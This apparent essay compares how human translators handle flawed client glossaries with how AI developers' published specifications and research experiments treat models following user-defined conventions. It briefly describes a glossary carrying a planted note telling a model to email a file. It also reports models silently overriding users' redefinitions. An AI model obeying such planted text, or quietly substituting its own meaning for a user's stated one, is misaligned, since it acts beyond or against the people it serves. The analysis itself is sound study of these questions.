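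The penalty for departing from the glossary depends on how severe the reviewer considers the error. Localazy's *Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM)* describes a version that assigns 1 point to a minor error, 5 to a major error and 25 to a critical error. One way to calculate the score is to subtract the total from 100. If a translator writes "bolt" in twelve places where the glossary requires "screw", the translation scores 88 if the reviewer treats each departure as minor and 40 if the reviewer treats each as major.

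A reviewer could also penalise a translator who obeyed the glossary by marking "screw" as a wrong term wherever the part is a bolt. This depends on the client, because each project team chooses which types of error to count. A team that checks only for agreement with the termbase will give full marks to a manual that tells fitters to use the wrong part. Researchers who test machine translation with glossaries often score it similarly, by counting matches with the glossary.

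Reviewers have good reasons to penalise departures from the glossary. They can check a word against its entry without settling an argument about taste, and if a translator changes "screw" to "bolt" in a manual, it may no longer match the parts catalogue. The system also lets reviewers give a justified departure a neutral grade, worth no points. But a score for following the specification doesn't measure whether the specification is good, so somebody has to raise any problems with it separately.

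The client may be unable to notice the problem. According to ASTM's 2014 edition, the person who orders a translation may not know the target language, and the reader is often someone else. The translator may then be the only person who has seen the glossary and can tell what the English will mean to a reader.

### What translators report doing

ProZ has twice polled its members on how they handle wrong translations in a client's glossary. The comments under these polls come from people who chose to write, so they describe how some translators work but cannot show how common each practice is.

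The first discussion was ProZ.com Staff (2006), *What do you do when the glossary supplied by a customer contains wrong translations?* Nearly everyone who replied on the first day told the client, but they did so at different points and used different words in the translation.

Some translators use the glossary's term and report the problem. One of them had become careful about corrections because there could be a reason for the term that the translator didn't know. Others use the correct term and explain why. One said that clients hire a translator to get things right, and another would change the term back if the client absolutely insisted, which rarely happened. Several contact the client before continuing, one of them to avoid wasting time. One in this group never changes a term without asking, because the client has probably used it in all its other documents and correcting it in one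 text would only cause confusion.

The most detailed reply came from a translator who chooses between the client's term and the correct one mainly based on past experience with the client. The translator also prefers the client's term if the text seems to be for internal use, or if the term is unusual but still easy to understand. If the client's term is "way off", the translator uses the correct one. Either way, the translator highlights the affected words and attaches a letter that explains the problem and offers to change them all.

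These criteria separate terms that are a matter of preference from terms that are incorrect, and they take account of outside readers. The highlighting matters as much as the choice of word, because it lets the client reverse the decision. A translator who substitutes "bolt" and tells the client has overridden the convention, but not silently.

The replies from 2015 vary more. Several people had never received a glossary from a client or had never found a mistake in one. Of the six who had found mistakes, four told the client. Another treated glossaries as "mere references", corrected them without comment and explained only if the client asked. The sixth had found terms that "made no sense at all" and replaced them with better ones from the client's other documents. This translator didn't tell the agency because its managers cared little about quality and the extra work would have cut into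 the small profit from a badly paid job.

In that last case, the client received a better text, but because the translator said nothing, the bad terms stayed in the glossary for the next translator to deal with. Another contributor worried about colleagues who had received the same multilingual glossary with errors in their own languages, and could only hope that they would speak up too.

Clients who hear about a problem do not always fix it. One translator reported some terms they disliked and was told to use them anyway. The contributor who called glossaries "mere references" later conceded that keeping a flawed term can be reasonable, since a company may have used it in hundreds of documents and will not pay to revise them all. Most contributors accept the client's decision. One quoted the Spanish saying "el que paga manda" (whoever pays is in charge). Some repeat their objection when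 they deliver the work, so that the client cannot later claim not to have known.

### The translator as an adviser

The German scholar Hans Vermeer developed a theory that fits this practice. In the 1970s and 1980s, he argued that a translation's purpose, or "skopos" in Greek, should determine how the translator works. The purpose comes from the commission, the client's instruction to produce a certain text for a certain use. Vermeer thought that translators should use their expertise in communication between the two cultures to assess the commission rather than simply carry it out. They should advise the client on whether it can achieve its purpose and negotiate changes if it cannot.

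On this view, a glossary is part of the commission and serves the same purpose as the rest of it. The machinery firm in case A wants an English manual that fitters can follow and that matches its catalogue. If fitters can't follow the manual in twelve places because it says "screw", the firm's instructions conflict, and the translator's job includes pointing this out.

An obvious weakness of Vermeer's theory is that a client's purpose may be bad. Christiane Nord, another German scholar, therefore added a principle of loyalty, which a translator owes to the author, the client and the readers. It differs from the faithfulness older theories demanded, which is a relation between texts rather than people. If a client wants something that would betray the author or the readers, Nord advises the translator to argue the point and, if necessary, refuse the work.

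For most glossary entries, loyalty to the client and loyalty to the reader require the same thing, because a firm that sells machines wants its customers to assemble them correctly. The two loyalties conflict in case C, where obeying the client would endanger patients. Nord's principle would allow the translator to refuse, however clear the commission was.

Professional codes contain similar duties in general terms. The charter of the International Federation of Translators makes translators solely responsible for their translations, whatever their contract with the client, and requires them to refuse to give a text an interpretation they disapprove of. Under the American Translators Association's code, members should convey meaning faithfully, accurately and impartially. A translator who asks the client about a doubtful term and then follows the answer can usually satisfy both codes.

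### A query about "Schraube"

A good query is easy to answer. Matis recommends a form with one question per row and columns for the file, the two terms, the context, comments and the client's answer. The context should be in the form because clients rarely have time to open the source file. Translators should propose a solution and ask the client to confirm it, since a client in a hurry may just reply "Yes" to "Does this mean A or B?"

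In case A, the translator might find an instruction to fasten a cover with four "Schrauben", beside a drawing that shows a nut on each one. The same thing happens in eleven other places. The query could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Place | Assembly manual, section 4.2, step 3; list of 11 similar places attached |
| Source term | Schraube |
| Glossary term | screw |
| Proposed term | bolt |
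| Context | "Abdeckung mit den vier Schrauben befestigen" (fasten the cover with the four Schrauben). The drawing shows a nut on each. |
| Question | Can you confirm that we should write "bolt" wherever the drawing shows a nut? |
| Comment | A fitter who reads "screw" may leave out the nut, and the cover could come loose. The draft keeps "screw", highlighted, until we hear from you. |
| Client's answer | |

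The form gives both renderings, and the translator groups all twelve places into one question for the client, as Matis advises for questions that can be generalised. If the engineer who will answer reads only German, the translator should explain in German how a bolt differs from a screw, since the engineer may not know the two English words.

The translator provisionally uses "screw" because the firm may have a reason for it that the translator doesn't know, and because the highlighting makes the word easy to change. Similarly, Cox (2017) explains in the American Translators Association's *To Ask or Not to Ask* that clients often ask patent translators to leave errors in the text and note them separately for the patent attorney.

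If the firm answers yes, the translator changes the twelve places and suggests a second glossary entry, so that "Schraube" becomes "bolt" where there is a nut and "screw" elsewhere. If it answers no because the catalogue lists all these parts as screws, the glossary should include the decision and the reason so that the next translator doesn't have to ask. The translator can still suggest "fasten the cover with the four screws and nuts", which keeps the firm's label and makes it clear to the fitter what to do. The client should be told that "nuts" isn't in the German sentence.

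Sometimes the client doesn't answer. Cox once waited more than a week for replies during a long job, while any misunderstanding spread through the rest of the text. She advises repeating the concern on delivery, then leaving the decision to the client. That is enough for a term that is a matter of preference, but if a missing nut could injure someone, a translator has good reason to press for an answer before the manual goes to print.

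### Where the comparison with an AI weakens

A model given the same glossary can write the same query, but it lacks a translator's professional standing. Translators have qualifications and a reputation, and may be liable for a mistake, so they have a reason to object and clients have a reason to listen. A model cannot pay damages, so any loss falls on the user, the developer or the reader. It therefore has a weaker claim to replace the user's term on the strength of its own expertise, which favours keeping the term and flagging it.

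Translators also get to know their clients. The ProZ member who chose between the two terms mainly on past experience could remember which clients welcomed corrections. A model may have no record of earlier conversations, and would then ask about "screw" every time. Writing the client's answer into the glossary, as translators already do, solves this problem.

Someone else usually checks a translator's work. ISO 17100 requires a person other than the translator to compare every translation with the original, although Barros found that the United Nations did this only for junior translators. A user may publish a model's output without a check, and ISO 17100 does not cover machine translation that a person corrects. A flag from the model may therefore be the only warning the user gets.

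Translators hesitate to query a glossary because queries take unpaid time and may annoy the client. A model has one advantage over them, which is that it can list twelve doubtful places in seconds without losing income, though the user still has to read the list.

Finally, a translator can decline the job and give up the fee. Colleagues may disagree, but the decision is the translator's. A model can also refuse a request, but its developer has largely shaped when it will do so, through training and written rules.

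## What AI developers tell their models to do

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long documents on how their models should behave, OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. Neither company appears to have written a rule specifically for stipulated conventions. The closest is a passage on translation in the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec. The rest of the answer has to come from general rules about authority, mistakes, honesty and harm.

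OpenAI replaced the 2025 edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 because, according to its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, more capable models must use judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Both companies describe the behaviour they want, but models don't always behave that way. In OpenAI's tests before the update, GPT-5.4 Thinking had a compliance rate of 87%.

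### Whose convention counts

Besides OpenAI and the user, a developer can give a model instructions. A developer is a business or programmer that builds a product on the model, such as a translation agency with its own app. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) ranked all possible instructions by authority, from highest to lowest:

1. root rules, which appear only in the Spec and which nobody can override
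2. system rules, which OpenAI can vary between products
3. the developer's instructions
4. the user's instructions
5. guidelines, which are defaults that give way even to hints from the context
6. quoted text, attached files, search results and the model's own earlier messages, which have no authority by themselves

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two editions and found this order "fundamentally unchanged".

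The list includes only instructions, so a model's prior knowledge is not on it. When a user defines "billion" as 10<sup>12</sup>, the only instruction that might conflict with the definition is the general instruction to be accurate, and a model can follow that by applying the definition consistently.

A developer's glossary takes priority over a user's convention. Suppose the machinery firm in case A builds a translation app and puts its glossary in the developer instructions. If an employee using the app asks for "bolt", the model should still use the glossary's "screw". In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer has set up a maths tutor to give only hints, and it still gives only hints when a student demands the full solution.

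The model should not hide the reason from the employee. In another of OpenAI's examples, a developer forbids the word "delve". If a user asks whether the model may use the word, it should admit that it can't. It should decline to answer only if the instruction is explicitly confidential.

The ranking doesn't settle every such conflict. The employee might want "bolt" in an email to a colleague, and the firm may never have meant its glossary to cover emails. OpenAI asks models to follow an instruction's purpose as well as its wording, so the model first has to work out whether the glossary applies to the email.

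Users often supply a glossary as an attached file, which has no authority until they say something like "use the attached glossary", and then only for the purpose they gave it. In OpenAI's example, a developer lets a customer's saved preferences set the style of replies but not their substance. The model thanks the customer in the preferred words and ignores a demand for discounts in the same text. Likewise, the model should follow a glossary's translation of "Schraube" but ignore a stray note in the comments column telling it to email the file to someone.

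If a user gives two conflicting conventions, the later one replaces the earlier. When it isn't clear whether the user has changed the subject, OpenAI's 2025 rule was to assume that the earlier context still applies, so "billion" would keep its special meaning in a follow-up question about the same report. Under the new edition, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, a model should not treat a request made in one context as a lasting preference unless the user says it is one, and a preference the model has inferred may not override an explicit instruction of the same or higher rank. In next month's report, the model should therefore use "billion" in its ordinary sense unless the user asks for the special one again.

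### When an instruction looks like a mistake

Under the 2025 edition, a model could set aside an instruction that was "suspected to be mistaken". Taken alone, this would let a model silently override a user, because a model that thought 10<sup>12</sup> was a slip could write "trillion" instead. Other passages narrowed this permission considerably. If the user might have made a mistake, such as leaving out a "not", the model was to lean towards asking before any action that could do harm. If a wrong guess would do little harm, the model could guess and say so. For example, a model asked about colleges in Rochester would list those in Rochester, New York, and offer to look at a different Rochester.

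OpenAI wanted the model to weigh the harm a wrong assumption could do against the nuisance of a question. A definition of "billion" as 10<sup>12</sup> gives little reason to suspect a mistake, since this was once the usual British meaning and the cognate words in German and French still have it. A definition of "billion" as 10<sup>11</sup> matches no established usage and is probably a typing error. If the user meant 10<sup>12</sup>, a question at the start would keep the model from making every figure in billions in the report ten times too large.

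OpenAI compared the model to a "conscientious employee" who may push back politely but respects the user's final decision, and it told models not to become persistent or argumentative. Most of the translators on ProZ treat their clients the same way.

The 2026 edition puts more weight on intention. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the model should grasp what people want rather than follow their words literally. OpenAI does not let the model use this to justify correcting a user's odd definitions. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, it warns that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency by substituting its own judgement. The model should consider how the user might respond to information they have overlooked and tell them about it, without treating its prediction of their decision as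 one they have already made.

OpenAI's example is an angry email that the sender might later regret, but the passage applies directly to conventions. Even if a model correctly predicts that a user would switch from "billion" to "trillion" after learning how American readers understand "billion", it should give the user that information and let them choose. Under the new edition, the model should also check with users when it expects that they might not endorse their request on reflection, and cover several readings of an ambiguous question where it can.

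OpenAI has moved its rule on side effects, such as deleting files or altering external documents, from the root level to the user level, so an explicit instruction can now override it. A user who wants the model to replace a term across hundreds of published manuals could tell it to go ahead without confirming each change. Mowshowitz regrets the move but reports an AI model's opinion that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do.

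### True statements in the user's words

Anthropic's current constitution, published in January 2026, applies its honesty rules to sincere assertions, which are statements Claude puts forward as true in its own voice. Claude is not lying when it argues an assigned side in a debate or plays a role the user has set up. It is also not lying when it answers within a framework, provided the context makes clear that it is taking the framework for granted. For example, Claude can explain what a religious teaching means to believers without endorsing the teaching.

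Case B is easier than the religious example because Claude can sincerely assert that the world has about 0.008 billion people without suspending any belief about the world, as long as the context makes clear what "billion" means.

An outside reader lacks that context and will conclude that the world has eight million people. Anthropic forbids Claude from deliberately creating false impressions through technically true statements. Following a user's definition without comment is not a deliberate attempt to mislead, so it might not break this rule. But Anthropic also wants Claude to volunteer useful information by default, and a user about to publish the report would want to know how people will read it.

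OpenAI's 2025 rule on lying leads to much the same result. By default, a model should not mislead users, developers or third parties, either by making false statements or by withholding something that would materially change the user's understanding. Invented statistics for a satirical article do not count as lies, because the user has no reasonable expectation of truth. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that only explicit instructions can override defaults such as truthfulness, which should not "quietly drift based on vibes". That restriction concerns facts rather than vocabulary, so a model can still infer what a user means by "billion" from the way they write.

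The two companies differ more when a developer sets the convention and the user hasn't seen it. A budgeting app's developer might tell the model to call any money left after the minimum credit card payment "savings". A user who still owes thousands on the card may then think they can afford a holiday. OpenAI's 2025 edition let developers override the truthfulness default with an explicit instruction. In its example, a chatbot named Fred may claim not to know which model it runs on, although OpenAI warns that developers who use its models to mislead people may be violating its usage policies. Anthropic lets developers restrict and adjust what Claude does for users, but does not let them turn Claude against users' interests. Claude could use the app's label, but it should tell a user who is relying on that label that the money is not really spare.

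### Output that nobody reads first

In its passage on translation, OpenAI told models to change only what the user or developer had asked them to change in a text. In a chat, the model was allowed to alert the user that a change was warranted. If a program was going to process the output, as when the developer had asked for "just the translation", the model was supposed to follow the instruction without comment.

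A coding example in OpenAI's 2025 edition shows how strict this is. A short function is meant to find the smallest number in a list, but it starts its search from zero, so it wrongly returns zero when every number is positive. A developer asks the model to add type labels to the code and output only the result. The model should add the labels without fixing or mentioning the bug. If a user makes the same request in a chat, the model should still leave the bug unfixed, but mention it below the code.

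Case A works the same way. In a chat, the model keeps "screw" and flags the twelve doubtful places. In an overnight job that feeds the translation straight into the firm's publishing software, it writes "screw" without comment, which is silent compliance. The practical reason is that a comment in the file could end up in the printed manual. But the firm then loses a warning that a human translator would probably have given.

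The firm can avoid this by giving the model a separate place to flag possible errors. Another example in the 2025 edition is a coding app that accepts only structured output but has a separate function for clarifying questions. A translation app could have a similar field for notes on the glossary.

Anthropic's constitution relies more on a general description of how a good professional behaves. A good professional says when a course of action seems mistaken and then respects the decision of the person in charge. Claude should also follow an unusual instruction from a developer if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for it, such as matching a parts catalogue, even if the developer doesn't state the reason. Claude should not do something other than what the user requested unless asked, so it should not change "screw" to "bolt" without permission. The constitution leaves more to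 Claude's judgement about how to raise a concern when its output goes directly into a file.

### A false claim about a dose

The rules on accuracy and lying would not be enough to stop a model from writing the leaflet in case C. OpenAI's are defaults that a user can explicitly override, and a user who insisted on the claim that patients may swap 5 mg and 50 mg tablets would arguably have overridden them.

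The rules on harm are stronger grounds for declining. In 2025, OpenAI described its root rules as mostly prohibitions, including on behaviour that could cause direct physical harm to people. It also mentioned incorrect medication dosages in its overview of risks, but as an example of a model making a mistake in carrying out a task. In case C, the user has made the mistake and the model would be carrying out the task correctly. Mowshowitz reports that the new edition sorts risks into manipulation by third parties, failures that originate with the model, and harmful instructions from users or developers. Case C belongs with the harmful instructions, even though the user may mean no harm.

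OpenAI's respect for the user's final decision does not help the user here either, because it makes most sense when the consequences fall mainly on the person deciding, and in this case they fall on patients. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that minimising harm now includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and that care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected.

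Anthropic asks Claude to weigh how likely and severe a harm is, whether it is reversible, how many people it affects and whether they have consented. All of these count against telling an unknown number of patients that they may take ten times their dose. If Claude declines, it should do so openly, because Anthropic regards it as dishonest to deliver a weakened version of the work while pretending otherwise. Claude therefore should not quietly reinterpret "equivalent". It can still offer to write the rest of the leaflet and describe the two strengths separately.

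The wholesaler's tally of packs sold breaks neither company's rules. The case is harder when a user replies that the 50 mg tablet is a new slow-release form and that patients can switch under the manufacturer's instructions. The model may have no way to check this. Anthropic would have Claude give more latitude to someone asking about maximum doses if it has good evidence that the person is a doctor, while remembering that people can pretend to be doctors. Neither company specifies how much evidence is enough for a leaflet that thousands of strangers will read. The model could sensibly start by asking for the approved product information.

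### Easy examples and hard cases

Mowshowitz's main criticism of the 2026 edition is that many of its new examples have "overdetermined answers", meaning that several considerations point the same way. Such examples do not teach a model or a reader what OpenAI wants when considerations conflict. Two of the examples that Cornelißen describes seem open to this objection, because hardly anyone would defend the opposite answer. In one, a model that pays invoices automatically should check with the user when a supplier's bank details have changed. In the other, a draft to a user's colleagues should not reveal a pregnancy that she once mentioned to the model.

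OpenAI has not replied directly to this criticism, but it had explained its approach to examples seven months earlier. It said that it keeps examples few, that they often use a hard prompt near an important decision boundary, and that larger sets of tests cover rarer situations. The 2025 edition's example of a function with a bug fits that description, because many programmers would want to hear about the bug, but OpenAI instructs the model not to mention it.

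Mowshowitz also contrasts OpenAI's reliance on rules with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the gap has widened. OpenAI argues that intelligence alone cannot settle which trade-offs to make, and that people can debate a boundary only if it is written down. It compares the Spec to a constitution that needs case law for unforeseen situations. The case for rules has some force for conventions, because an agency that sends thousands of pages through a model needs to know in advance that the model will apply the glossary every time. Judgement matters more when the glossary's author has overlooked something, and no list of rules can cover every such oversight.

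A useful hard example would be an overnight translation job where the glossary term "screw" could lead a fitter to leave the nut off a safety guard, and the output format has no room for notes. Under the 2025 edition, the model should normally deliver the translation without comment, and should break the required format only if keeping to it would violate a higher rule. The example could clarify whether a loose guard is close enough to "direct physical harm" to count as such a violation.

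## Experiments with redefined words

Rules about when a model should follow a user's definition assume that it can. Researchers test this by redefining words. The best current models pass the simplest tests almost every time, but small models, and many larger ones from a few years ago, often go back to the usual meaning.

### The Redefine task

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Such tasks are unusual because models generally improve with more parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and more training text. The contest drew 99 submissions and awarded 11 prizes (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023, *Inverse Scaling*).

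One of the winners was Redefine, submitted by Xudong Shen. It has 1,244 items, and a typical one redefines π as 462 and asks for the first digit of π. The model has two options, "4" and "3", and the researchers record which one it assigns the higher probability. The people who checked a sample of the items agreed with the intended answer every time.

McKenzie and colleagues ran the task on several series of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and others. In every series, the largest model did worse than the smallest. The smallest models all beat chance, but more than half of the largest did not. The task's design almost guarantees that these failures were silent overrides, since a model that can only choose between "4" and "3" cannot refuse or comment, and finding a first digit leaves little room for a reasoning error.

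*The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023) reports the same problem in code. A short Python program swaps the names of two built-in functions, so that "print" measures length and "len" prints. Printing the length of x now requires "len(print(x))", but large models preferred the usual "print(len(x))".

Wu and Xiao (2026) report in *When Local Definitions Are Missing* that GPT-6 Astra follows the new meaning on 99.8% of the Redefine items.

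Part of the improvement probably comes from training models to follow instructions, because most models in the contest had only learned to predict text. But such training did not always help at the time. In another prize-winning task, models had to repeat a sentence exactly, including a misspelling such as "prios" for "priors". Larger models were more likely to correct it, and this tendency was stronger in two series trained further to be helpful or to follow instructions.

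### Why a familiar meaning competes with an instruction

A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next piece of text. Its training and the prompt both influence these probabilities, so when a prompt redefines a word, what the model learned about that word in training still affects what it writes.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how hard this competition can be. Suppose training favours the usual meaning of "billion" over the user's by 999 to 1, and the user's instruction multiplies the odds in favour of the new meaning by some factor. On a logarithmic scale, multiplying becomes adding:

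log-odds of the user's meaning = contribution of training + contribution of the instruction

With natural logarithms, training contributes −6.9 to the log odds of the new meaning. An instruction that contributes +6.9 multiplies the odds by about 1,000, which only makes the two meanings equally likely. For the model to use the new meaning 99% of the time, the instruction has to contribute about 11.5, which multiplies the odds by almost 100,000.

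This also suggests why larger models could do worse. A larger model learns the patterns in its training text more thoroughly, so the odds it gives the usual meaning might rise from 99:1 to 999:1. Unless it also responds more strongly to instructions, it will follow the new definition less often. McKenzie and colleagues give a similar explanation, which they call a "strong prior".

Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, measured how much a redefined word's usual meaning influenced 11 open models with up to 9 billion parameters. In one prompt, a glossary defines "doctor" as "forest", and the model has to supply a word related to "doctor". Wang compared the probability of "forest", which fits the definition, with that of "hospital", which fits the usual meaning. The control prompts replaced "doctor" with a word that has weaker associations, such as "class".

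In one of the models, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, the average lead of "forest" over "hospital" fell from 16.6 on the logarithmic scale in the control prompts to 8.0 when the defined word was "doctor". The odds in favor of "forest" fell from about 17 million to 1 to about 3,000 to 1. "Forest", the answer that fits the definition, was still far more likely, so a test of the model's answer alone would not have detected a problem.

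Wang's results also show that the simple sum overstates the problem. If the two contributions added up, each extra unit of preference for the usual meaning would take a full unit away from the new one, but in these models it took away only about 0.09. One possible reason is that a definition adds evidence for the new meaning and also acts as an instruction to disregard the old one. The larger models and those trained to follow instructions showed less interference, the opposite of the pattern in the contest.

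### New values for constants and units

*Pitfalls of Scale* (Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models from the Llama 3, Mistral, Claude, Command and Titan families on harder versions of the π question. The newest was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the results are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

The researchers redefined 15 constants, including π, the speed of light and zero. Some prompts gave a constant a new value, such as 4.5, 500 or −10 for π. Others replaced one constant with another, such as π with Planck's constant, which has 33 zeros between the decimal point and its first nonzero digit. The questions had three levels of difficulty. For π, the researchers asked for its first digit, π multiplied by 3, and the Earth's surface area.

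Stringli and colleagues call an answer "anchored" if it would have been correct without the redefinition. The table shows how many of the 15 answers were anchored for three sizes of Llama 3, when the models answered in their own words and faced the most extreme redefinitions.

| Parameters | New value: first digit | New value: simple calculation | New value: harder problem | Swap: first digit | Swap: simple calculation | Swap: harder problem |
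|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 70 billion | 1 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 405 billion | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 8 |

Models gave the familiar answer more often on multiple-choice questions, which listed it as an option. On the harder problems with swapped constants, the largest Llama model chose the familiar answer 14 times out of 15.

Stringli and colleagues conclude that larger models hold on to their prior knowledge more. In the table, this is clear only for the harder problems, and even that result calls for caution, because a model can only fall back on an answer it knows. Without any redefinition, the smallest Llama solved 8 of the 15 harder problems, while the largest solved 11. This difference accounts for some of the apparent effect of model size, though probably not all of it.

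The other reason is that many of the harder problems are about the world rather than the redefined symbol. If "π" is only a label that now stands for 500, the Earth's surface area is still about 510 million square kilometres, and the formula for a sphere needs a different symbol for 3.14159. A model that gives the usual figure is correct, but the study counts its answer as anchored. The same applies to a question about the diagonal of a square after a prompt redefines √2. A user might instead want the model to imagine a world with different geometry, but the word "redefine" doesn't make that clear.

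Most of the simple calculations avoid this problem because they use the symbol itself, as in "What is π multiplied by 3?" On these calculations, the largest Llama model gave one anchored answer out of 15 after a swap and none after a new value.

The researchers also redefined 16 units, which is closer to what users might ask for. One prompt gives a minute 100 seconds and asks how many seconds a runner needs for 42 km at 170 metres per minute. The run takes about 247 minutes, which is about 24,700 seconds under the new definition and 14,800 under the usual one. Models anchored less on units than on constants, although the larger Llama and Mistral models still anchored more than the smaller ones. Stringli and colleagues suggest that anchoring was weaker for units because people rarely use their values in calculations. Another possible reason is that nearly all of these questions name the redefined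 unit, which makes it clear that the definition applies.

An anchored answer overrides the user's redefinition, though the study's categories do not show whether the model mentioned the redefinition before ignoring it. Some models refused instead. When the smallest Llama answered in its own words without worked examples, refusals made up 56% of the answers that were neither correct nor anchored, compared with 1% for the largest. The rest of these answers were blank or wrong, including errors in reasoning. Adding worked examples to the prompt nearly eliminated the smallest Llama's refusals and was often the best way to reduce anchoring. Asking a model to reason step by step did not reliably help, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's extended thinking mode made little difference.

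With numbers, a model can also follow a convention partway. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Use the Scale They Are Given* (2026) tested eight models that answer questions about videos. Each question supplied a measurement, such as an object's speed, from which the model had to work out another quantity. When the researchers multiplied the supplied measurement by ten, a typical model's answer grew only about fivefold. In a report, such an error would be worse than ignoring the user's scale entirely, because the figure fits neither that scale nor the usual one, so nobody could convert it back.

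### Redefined logic operators

Circuit designers often work with symbols that a specification or an exam paper defines in its own way. For *When Models Ignore Definitions*, Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 short problems in logic and circuit design and gave them to Claude Haiku 4.5, ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Some problems redefined an operator or a component, while others left out necessary information or contained a contradiction.

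In the usual notation, AB means "A and B", A + B means "A or B", and A′ means "not A". One prompt announces that AB now means A + B and asks the model to simplify AB + A′B. The two readings give different results:

- With the usual meaning, the expression says that B is true together with either A or not A, so it simplifies to B.
- With the new meaning, it becomes A + B + A′ + B, which is always true because either A or not A must hold.

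Claude applied the new definition, but ChatGPT and Gemini both silently overrode it and answered B. A reader who checked their algebra against a textbook would have found no mistake.

Claude failed on a different prompt, which described a NAND gate as a circuit component whose output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. That is how an AND gate behaves, whereas a NAND gate's output is 0 only when both inputs are 1. Claude openly rejected the prompt's definition and used the standard one, while ChatGPT accepted the prompt's definition. Thota and colleagues mark Claude wrong because their scoring requires models to follow the definition in the prompt.

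That condition matters because the prompt, as Thota and colleagues quote it, doesn't clearly stipulate anything. "NAND gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1" could just as well be a student's mistake about how real NAND gates work, in which case Claude was right to correct it. They give credit for rejecting other false premises, such as a made-up "Reverse Absorption Law". A model therefore has to decide from a few words whether the user is defining a term or getting a fact wrong, and a marker can reasonably disagree with its choice.

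Claude and ChatGPT each scored 85.7% on the problems that redefined something, and Gemini scored 71.4%. These percentages fit a set of seven problems, with one mistake each for Claude and ChatGPT and two for Gemini. The published figures are not entirely consistent, since Gemini's overall score of 80% implies six mistakes in 30 problems, but the list of failures marks it wrong on eight. Some of those eight were reasoning errors that involved no redefinition. In one, Gemini solved an equation but dropped the condition under which the solution holds. The study shows that a strong model of early 2026 could still silently override a one-line definition, but it is too small to show how often this happens.

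### Knowing the answer and following the instruction

When a model gets a redefined problem wrong, it may have ignored the instruction or been unable to do the task. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (Farajidizaji and Raina, 2026) separated these two causes by giving models each problem twice. The first instruction asked for the normal answer, and the second changed the task. The changed tasks were to choose a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, label a text with the opposite of its true sentiment, or return twice the answer to a sum.

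Asking for the opposite label is similar to stipulating that "positive" means "negative" and vice versa. The other two tasks change what the model must do rather than what a word means, but they also give a clear instruction that conflicts with a strong habit.

The researchers then calculated an instruction-following failure rate, which considers only the problems that a model solved under the normal instruction. It is the share of these on which the model still gave the normal answer after the instruction had changed:

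failure rate = (problems with the normal answer both times) ÷ (problems solved under the normal instruction)

Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. When told to choose a wrong option, it still chooses the correct one on 67 of those 70. Its failure rate is 67 ÷ 70, or about 96%. This rate excludes the 30 questions it originally answered incorrectly.

Farajidizaji and Raina tested five sizes of Qwen3.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, on nine datasets. The table gives the failure rates for one dataset from each task, averaged over three wordings of the instruction.

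| Parameters | Choose a wrong option (RACE-Middle) | Give the opposite sentiment (Rotten Tomatoes) | Double the answer (MultiArith) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 95.7% | 93.6% | 60.7% |
| 2 billion | 98.0% | 84.1% | 21.5% |
| 4 billion | 80.7% | 36.8% | 19.9% |
| 9 billion | 25.1% | 49.9% | 5.2% |
| 27 billion | 4.2% | 8.6% | 17.7% |

The smallest model answered 70% of the reading questions in the first column correctly, so it could do the task, but when told to do the reverse, it did the original task again. The largest model nearly always complied on these questions. Within this family, larger models were generally better at following an unusual instruction, the opposite of what the contest had found in older models.

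A model that picked at random after the change would have a failure rate of 25% with four options and 50% with two labels, so the 9-billion-parameter model's results in the first two columns are close to chance. The first two figures in the last column are based on very few problems, because the two smallest models could solve fewer than one in ten of the 180 sums.

Wording mattered a great deal for the mid-sized models. On sentences from financial news, the 9-billion-parameter model's failure rate had a standard deviation of 47 points across the three wordings, so the model must have mostly followed one wording and mostly ignored another. If a small model ignores a convention, the user may therefore get a better result by rephrasing the convention.

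For multiple-choice and sentiment questions, the researchers looked only at the probabilities of the permitted letters or labels, so models had no way to refuse, and the failures there are silent overrides. For the sums, they extracted the final number from the model's reply and counted a failure only if it was the original answer. A model that tried to double 24 and wrote 46 was wrong, but this didn't count as a failure. The failure rate therefore measures how often models fall back on the original answer, and a low rate for the sums doesn't prove that they gave the right one.

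The researchers had also turned off the models' written reasoning, which can affect accuracy. *Context Is King* (2026) gave open models a new order for the months or the signs of the zodiac. When a question needed only one step, the more capable models followed the new order perfectly, while weaker ones went back to the usual order. With two or more steps, accuracy fell if the models had to answer at once, but they succeeded when they could work through the sequence step by step. A capable model that gets the third month in a new order wrong may therefore have accepted the convention but lost its place in the sequence. One way to find out is to check whether its answer is the month that the ordinary calendar would give.

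### Why these tests cannot measure judgement

The items in these experiments are short and artificial, and almost none of them give the model a good reason to object. For example, no one will use an answer based on π = 462 to build anything, and no outside reader will see it. The right response is nearly always to apply the definition without comment, so the experiments measure whether a model can follow a convention but not whether it knows when it should.

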